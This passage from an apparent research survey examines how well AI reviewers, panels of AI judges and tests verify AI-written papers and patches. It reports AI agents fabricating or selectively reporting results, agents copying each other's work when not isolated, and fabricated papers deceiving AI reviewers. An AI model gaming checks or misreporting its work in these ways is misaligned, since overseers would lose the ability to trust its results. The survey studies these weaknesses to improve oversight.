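However, different systems carried out the two kinds of review, so the scores may have fallen partly because the reviewers with access to the artifacts were stricter. The scores of Claude Code and Kimi Code also fell by almost the same amount despite very different mismatch rates, so the fall is a poor guide to how much an agent fabricated. The three reviewing agents had also written the papers, so each graded some of its own work. The mismatch rates are firmer evidence, because two people checked them against the files.

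The manuscript-only reviewer also had trouble with papers by humans. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR submissions, and it scored the accepted ones only 0.25 points higher on average. Human reviewers scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones (6.54 versus 5.02). This comparison favors the humans, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. But 0.25 points is small even relative to the spread of the AI reviewer's own scores. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

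Zhang and colleagues also read each AI review and judged whether it amounted to an acceptance. It did for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. If we treat ICLR's decisions as correct, a favorable review has a likelihood ratio of 1.46 (0.76 ÷ 0.52). ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a favorable review would raise the probability that a paper was accepted from 32% to 41%.

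Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the effect of access more cleanly in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, keeping the method of review the same and changing only the material it covered. Their AI auditor looked for four flaws in machine-written research: convenient choices of benchmark, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for the same comparison, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would presumably be right half the time. The researchers told the auditor which flaws to look for, and a reviewer without that hint might benefit less from the logs.

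A reviewer needs more than the paper to detect selective reporting. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2, a system that writes research papers, choose one of five candidate projects to develop. They had reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system chose that project in 49% of trials, compared with 0% when the scores agreed. A finished paper would describe only the chosen project, so its readers couldn't tell that there had been four others.

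Sometimes a reviewer can examine the product itself instead of a description of it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor could query medical prediction models with planted flaws, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the model with the smallest flaw. A fixed script written for the purpose found the flaws in all 24 models, so an AI reviewer isn't always the best tool, even when it does well.

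### How many errors reviewers catch

To measure how often reviewers miss errors, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know. Most plant the errors themselves, and the share that reviewers find varies widely. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small open models trained specifically on reviews found about 2% or less. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual systems found between 30 and 71 of them.

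Severe errors are generally easier to find than subtle ones, but the best systems in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues still caught 57–73% of the subtle ones. Missing information was harder to find. Every system Litvak tested overlooked the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. This is a particular problem for reviews of agents' work, because an agent can leave out failed runs or discarded data without writing anything false.

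Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues did. They had the systems review the original papers as well and checked the problems they reported. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. Objections to a paper's mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading models, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

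Planted errors may also differ from the ones agents make. An AI model inserted the errors in the studies by Biswas and by Zubeldia, usually as a small edit to an otherwise finished paper. Real errors can run through a whole project, and nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to detect than planted ones.

Understanding how an error affects the conclusion is a harder test for a reviewer. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, typically changing 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder design and got credit only if it chose correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models, and human validators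 considered only about 86% of the pairs valid, so this score probably understates how well the model would do on typical flaws.

Reviewers of software can read the code, but they still approve many bad patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines 90 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests showed that 55 of them were wrong. The table shows how many of the wrong patches each of three models accepted at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering.

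| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

These are false-positive rates, so they limit how strong the evidence from an approval can be. Even if Opus at high effort accepted every correct patch, the likelihood ratio of its approval would be 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2. It would accept 35 correct patches and about 25 wrong ones. These cases were hard because the original tests had already filtered out the more obvious failures, but in practice, too, an AI reviewer often sees only patches that have passed the tests.

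### Whether AI reviews match human ones

Human reviewers miss errors too, so some researchers compare AI reviews with human ones. The AAAI-26 survey is the main evidence of how people regard AI reviews in practice. Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and thoroughness (0.48). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

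These answers are user ratings, so non-response may bias them. Respondents also knew which reviews came from an AI. The AI reviews gave no recommendation, whereas an unwelcome human review could come with a low score. That may be one reason authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to review faculty members' drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the papers once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones without being told which were which, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews were rated better on every criterion, cited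 no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

The bioinformatician Heng Li disputes this kind of evidence in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li objects that an AI judge thinks like an AI reviewer, and that editors who haven't read a paper closely can't judge the scientific depth of its reviews. King and Worthington tried to address the first problem by using a judge from a different company, rewriting human reviews in the AI's style and checking claims against the manuscripts. Those steps can rule out a preference for AI prose. But two models may also weigh criticisms in the same way, and changing the style wouldn't reveal that.

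Li also worries about the work that reviews create. Journals require authors to answer every comment, and Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 points. Authors at AAAI-26 didn't have to answer every comment, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after revision. These are fair objections. Li's conclusion that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews is less well supported, because the studies Li cites have conflicting results. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but in the much larger AAAI-26 survey, authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria.

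The best evidence on individual criticisms comes from scientists who know the subject. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three judgments, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated humans. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

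This comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because the researchers told them to raise at most five points per paper. They raised 4.2 on average, while human reviews contained 8.8. A human reviewer who listed only the five best points might also have scored higher. The AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans didn't share, such as not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long files and exaggerating minor issues. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review, so they added something even where they didn't do better overall.

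Good comments don't guarantee a useful score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their scores. Human scores are noisy too. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A low correlation with human scores is therefore weak evidence that the AI scores are wrong.

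Baumann and colleagues also analyzed 8,015 submissions that had received at least one human review and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. Counting ties as half, a random accepted paper had a higher average human score than a random rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison is fairer than the one in ResearchArena, because both kinds of reviews were part of the conference's process and could influence its decisions. It still favors the humans somewhat. Only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so human averages usually rested on more reviews and probably carried more weight.

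Some AI reviewers reach the right verdict on bad work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors grade the results. The agents repeatedly asked for AI reviews of their drafts. Their review process never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later cited in rejecting the agents' two papers. But with only two papers, both bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The reviews also did little to improve the work, because the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

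### Biases of a single reviewer

AI reviewers differ greatly in how generous they are. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) had six models rate the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Average rating | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
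| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text | 8.43 | 99% |

For comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before. A rating of 6 would be high for Haiku and low for Flash, so ratings from different models need a common scale before they can be compared. A common scale wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66.

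Models may also favor their own writing. Leysen and colleagues cite experiments in which AI judges preferred their own outputs, possibly because the text was familiar, and others in which they rated AI-written papers above human-written ones. The evidence from real reviews is less clear. In one analysis, AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient toward AI-assisted papers, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for paper quality. Using a model from a different company as the reviewer is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against a preference that all models share.

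Rewording a paper can raise its score without new research. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI model papers with their AI reviews, asked it to rewrite the papers, and sent the new versions back to AI reviewers. The average score rose by 0.45 points. Some of that gain may reflect clearer writing, which a reviewer might reasonably reward, but rewriting doesn't make an experiment sounder. Deliberate deception can have a much larger effect. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the strategy used to deceive them.

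The flawed experiment designs that Ebadian and colleagues created show some of what misleads reviewers. Models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it was more specific, openly disclosed its flaw or followed common practice. In one case, a model noticed that information had leaked into a method's training but preferred this to an unspecified procedure because the leak was disclosed. The order of the two designs also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in 66% of individual comparisons, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It usually did better when the sound design came first.

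Recent models also draw on appendices far more than human reviewers do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that 62% of the weaknesses in AI reviews of ICLR 2027 papers drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2021–2024. The difference was smaller for weaknesses that concerned only the appendix (14.2% in AI reviews and 4.4% in human reviews), and the AI reviews covered papers with longer appendices. Ghosh and colleagues consider this a bias because it produces many complaints about small technical details and few about the paper's central idea. It could be partly an advantage in reviewing agents' work, since a careful reviewer should read the details that people skip. It becomes a problem when the reviewer gives a small detail in the appendix the same weight as a flaw in the main argument.

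Finally, some reviewers react to how much of the work an AI is said to have done. Leysen and colleagues replaced the statement about AI use in each of the 150 submissions and left the rest unchanged. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered Argon's average rating by 0.48 points, Sonnet's by 0.19 and Jev's by 0.11. A statement that the whole paper was the work of AI lowered the ratings from all six reviewers, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

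Small penalties can change decisions near a cutoff. In a simulation where a single AI reviewer chose the best 27.4% of papers, the share of accepted papers that then failed was 8–18 percentage points higher after disclosing the agent's role than after a repeat review. Leysen and colleagues suggest withholding this disclosure from the reviewer. Agents' papers may be worse on average and so deserve more doubt, but an assessment that already starts from the agent's base rate would count that information twice if the reviewer also applied it.

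## How much a panel of AI reviewers adds

A single AI reviewer misses many errors, so evaluators often use several models and combine their verdicts. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. If each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters' errors are independent, the group's chance of choosing correctly rises with its size and approaches 100% (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*).

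Suppose each judge on a panel is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority vote is right 70% of the time however many judges there are.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. AI models plausibly have this problem because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. This makes the models competent but may also give them the same blind spots.

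### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. A formula from survey statistics estimates it:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

Here *k* is the number of judges on the panel. Each judge has a list with a 1 for each item it got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right. The error correlation is the correlation between two judges' lists, averaged over all pairs of judges.

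The formula follows from how averaging reduces random error. Averaging *k* independent judgements divides the variance, which is the square of the typical error, by *k*. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by the effective number.

For nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding similar judges raises this number toward a limit of 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

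| Judges on the panel | Effective number at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

Suppose two judges each get 30% of items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 17%, so the second judge repeats more than half of the first one's mistakes.

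Correlated errors also weaken the evidence about a single output. In the invented patch example from the first section, a reviewer approves 85% of good patches and 40% of bad ones, so one approval raises the probability that a patch is good from 40% to 59%. Approval from a second, independent reviewer with the same approval rates would raise it to 75%. If the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.391 among good patches and among bad ones, the second approval would raise it only to 67%.

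### Nine judges worth about two

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

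| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last column come from simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones. The real panel fell well short of these predictions on every dataset. It did about as well as the best single judge on MNLI and worse on the other three datasets. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate on MNLI.

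Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where at least one judge disagreed.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the sentences can be ambiguous. All nine judges missed the official answer on 51 pairs, but on 22 of those, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen it. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

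Mixing models from different companies helped very little. The average error correlation was 0.389 for models from different companies and about 0.44 for models from the same company. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven. Choosing judges by their measured correlations worked better than choosing them by company. The least correlated group of four was equivalent to 2.09 independent judges, as many as the average panel of seven, but Kohli could identify that group only because the correct answers were known.

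More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' agreement without knowing the right answers, scored 70.7% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. A method that used the measured correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and reduced the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

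All of these tasks involve choosing one of two or three labels, and several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old. A reviewer of a patch or a paper has far more to examine, so different reviewers could find different things. The numbers 2.18 and 2.6 are therefore specific to this panel and task, and evaluators should measure the correlation for their own panels.

### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

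Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, each verdict will become more accurate as models improve, but a second or third verdict will add less information.

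The researchers then used one model as the judge, with its own answers as the answer key for grading other models. It scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also scored stronger models too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it couldn't answer itself.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives other models a point for each answer that matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the weaker model scores 72. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including the judge's 80. It gets no points for the other 10, which the judge got wrong, but it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 6 of the 10 questions both missed, so it scores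 86. The judge's scores differ by only 14 points, although the stronger model answered 30 more questions correctly.

Researchers disagree about why models err together. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, an independent working paper (Zinner, 2026), suggests that it is mainly because some questions are hard for every model. Across 27,842 test items, the median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498. After adjustment for each item's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, practically zero.

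That adjustment probably removes too much. It estimates an item's difficulty from the AI models' own answers, so it would count a blind spot they all share as difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among people as a separate measure of difficulty, and it explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, though up to about a third on other datasets. The cause of the shortfall doesn't change how far someone can trust a panel's verdict, because that person doesn't know which outputs are hard, but it does affect the remedy. If the outputs are simply hard, replacing one model with another won't help much, and the reviewers may need better evidence, such as the code and logs.

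### Panels that review papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on actual reviewing. It compares eight models from different families with the recorded judgements of human reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the eight together were worth only 2.4–3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even when pooled, the eight models' reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

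Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes another experiment, in which nine AI models each made a final decision on every paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage because the conferences had based their own decisions on them.

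The study measures agreement with human reviewers, not whether the papers were sound. If an AI reviewer found a real flaw that every human had overlooked, that did not lower the count of missed weaknesses. Two or three human reviewers is also close to the number a paper normally gets, and AI reviews are very cheap. The result is mainly a problem for people who treat eight approvals as eight separate pieces of evidence.

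The written comments overlap too. In the study of *Nature*-family papers from the previous section, Kim and colleagues found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two humans. Baumann and colleagues report a similar "hivemind effect" at ICLR. Overlap means that each additional review adds less, though it isn't always bad, because two careful reviewers should both notice a serious flaw.

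Human panels may be losing some of their independence as reviewers start to use AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI model to list and match the criticisms in conference reviews. At ICLR, the overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% to 21.3% in a year. Pairs of reviews that a detector classified as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than other pairs for the same paper. A third review still added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12 the year before.

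### What agreement can't reveal

Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are accurate, because reviewers that share the same errors could agree just as often. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide whether each review had mentioned each planted error, and the three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. Relying on agreement may be fine for a simple matching task like this one.

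*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented example. Three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of these. Nobody has checked the other 800, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% (120 of 920) to all of the acceptable papers.

The overlaps between the reviewers narrow this range. Of the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, 30 came from the first reviewer alone, 30 from the second alone and 6 from both. If those two found acceptable papers independently, the number that all three missed would be 30 × 30 ÷ 6, or 150. If they tend to find the same ones, as AI reviewers usually do, it would be higher. The panel has therefore found at most 44% of the acceptable papers (120 of 270). A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 more, because each of the first three found 30 that the other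 two missed, and the fourth would have to find papers that all three missed.

Agents4Science, a conference for papers by AI agents, used a panel in this way. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), three AI reviewers scored 253 submissions and advanced the 79 that averaged at least 4 out of 6. Human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews, accepted 48 of the 79, or 61%. This suggests that a paper that passed the panel had a reasonable chance of being good. The experts didn't review the other 174 submissions, so it's unclear how many good papers the panel turned away. The panel may have found anywhere from 22% of the acceptable papers, if all 174 were acceptable, to 100%, if none were.

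### Whether discussion helps

Newsroom America reports that when the AI reviewers in the study by Wei and colleagues read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, saw something similar among agents doing research. They had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about the same stock-market data. The agents worked independently, then revised their work after written AI reviews, and finally revised it again after seeing the five top-rated reports. (In trial runs without strict isolation, agents had found and copied each other's work.)

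The written reviews led 42% of the agents to change how they measured something, but the spread of their estimates stayed almost the same. Seeing the top reports had a much larger effect, reducing the spread by 80–99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. But much of this convergence was imitation. On a question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had worked out which measure was better, most of the switching should have gone in one direction.

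These questions had several defensible answers, so agreement wasn't necessarily desirable. Mathematics problems are a cleaner test of whether discussion makes answers more accurate. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) used panels of two copies of one model and one different model, called the peer. All three answered separately and then revised their answers after reading the others'. It compared the results with those of a discussion among three copies of the first model.

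If the peer was better at the task than the other two, one round of discussion with the peer raised their accuracy by 9.58 percentage points more than discussion with a copy of themselves did. If the peer was worse, the extra gain was only 0.49 points. The gain was roughly proportional to the peer's lead multiplied by how often the others accepted its correct answers. In the five settings with a full comparison, the panel's majority answer never did better than the best result of its most influential member, even though other members sometimes had correct answers that this member lacked.

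The same influence can do harm. When Nilayam and colleagues told the stronger peer to defend a plausible wrong answer, the other two did 4.82 points worse on average than among copies of themselves. With only six pairings, this difference could be chance.

These were mostly small or older models, and solving a problem is different from reviewing someone else's solution. Still, the results suggest that discussion mainly spreads what the strongest member already knows. An evaluator who knows which model is strongest could use that one alone. Otherwise, it makes sense to record each reviewer's verdict before discussion, because agreement afterwards may only mean that the others adopted one reviewer's answer.

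### Where panels do help

Kohli compares panels with the best single judge, which is a demanding standard because an evaluator needs correct answers to know which judge is best. The best judge also varied by task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the panel was 72.0% accurate, while picking one of the nine judges at random would give 67.5% on average. Kohli notes that an influential 2024 study in favor of panels also compared them with the average judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

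Panels are more useful for finding faults than for voting. If only one reviewer notices a real error, a majority vote will reject it, but a combined list of the faults each reviewer found will include it. The best single system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing that one run had missed, so the gain came from using different systems.

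The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard tended to miss the same errors. All 11 missed seven of the 100 errors. If each system had missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. A combined list also includes every system's false alarms, so someone has to check it.

Panels can also rank outputs by comparing them in pairs. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of papers from the ICLR 2024 conference and used the Bradley-Terry model to combine the results into a ranking. From this ranking, they selected as many papers as the conference had accepted and counted citations.

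| How the papers were selected | Average citations |
|---|---|
| AI comparisons of pairs of papers | 20.00 |
| The conference's human reviewers | 19.36 |
| Ratings based on three AI reviews | 11.41 |
| At random | 8.56 |

The AI ratings did poorly because most of them were 6 or 7 out of 10, so they barely distinguished the papers. Comparing papers in pairs avoids this problem, and also the problem of some models rating more harshly than others.

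The method needs many comparisons. With about 1,000 among more than 7,000 papers, the selection was close to random, and the gains began to level off only after about 100,000. One model made all of these comparisons, so they reduced its random error but not its biases. It chose only 12% of the papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%. Its selection also covered less novel topics and included more papers from a few prestigious institutions. Those preferences may have raised its score, because citations partly reflect a paper's visibility.

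## Verification by tests and by formal proofs

Programs can check some properties of an output directly. A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, while a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof. Confident wording in the output doesn't affect either result. But both methods check only the conditions that someone wrote down, which often differ slightly from what that person wanted.

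### What a passing test establishes

Suppose a function adds 8% sales tax, and a test gives it a price of 100 and expects 108. Passing the test shows that the function handles that price correctly, but the test doesn't check refunds or empty fields. A larger test suite covers more inputs, but passing it still shows only that the function does what the tests specify on those inputs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies of such checks. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests in use, and "correct" only if it meets the software's actual requirements.

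Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent receives a problem report that the project's developers resolved years ago, and the code as it was before their fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix. The second set passes before and after the fix, so a failure there means the agent's patch broke something.

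Even a simple pass depends on the harness, the program that runs the tests and reads the results. Wu and colleagues describe a study of SWE-bench Verified in which correcting how the harness read its logs changed the verdict on 79 patches. In an older experiment, an automated system repaired the interpreter for the PHP programming language, and the repaired interpreter was then used to help judge the results of its own tests.

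### Wrong work that passes

A test can run the relevant code and still miss an error. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task about how Django, a web framework, gives a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the correct fix converts it first. The tests only try passwords that are already text, and 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task where the tests check only one function's output. A patch can fix that function, omit a necessary change to the code that processes web addresses, and still pass.

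Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 strengthen the benchmark's tests. It first wrote new tests for each task, then added tests for relevant lines of code that those tests didn't run. Finally, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. The first new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding the tests for unrun lines raised the number of such tasks only to 198, and adding the tests against wrong patches raised it to 251.

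Thirty leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47. Another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

The 19.8% is a share of the passing patches, but the same data give a rough false-positive rate. Thirty systems attempted 500 tasks each, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were bad, and so were the 2,184 passing patches that the new tests rejected, there were 6,143 bad attempts in total, and the original tests let through 36% of them. Even if every good patch passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be only 1 ÷ 0.36, or 2.8. This is close to the 3.17 in the invented patch example.

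Agents also write their own tests and use them to choose among candidate patches. An agent that misreads the problem can build the same mistake into both the patch and the test. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues summarize, 47.8% of the patches that passed AI-written tests also passed the benchmark's tests. The AI-written tests rejected four in five of the patches that would have passed the benchmark's tests.

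In a second, more demanding experiment, the best AI-written tests failed on the old code and passed with the developers' fix on 59% of tasks. They also accepted every good sampled patch and rejected every bad one on only 9% of tasks. Part of the difference arises because a single wrong result in a large pool of patches counts as a failure.

### Correct work that fails

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of these tasks:

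- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test loaded a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

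The audit examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests should be most common, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of all 500. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, partly reasoning that maintainers had merged the original fixes. That reasoning seems weak, because a good fix can come with tests that reject every other good fix.

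The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required the parameter `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of Django. When a test requires an arbitrary detail that the description omits, a model may pass more because it memorized the detail in training than because of its skill.

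OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers considered missing test coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's AI-assisted review, so the AI reviewers may have been less likely to notice what the tests left out.

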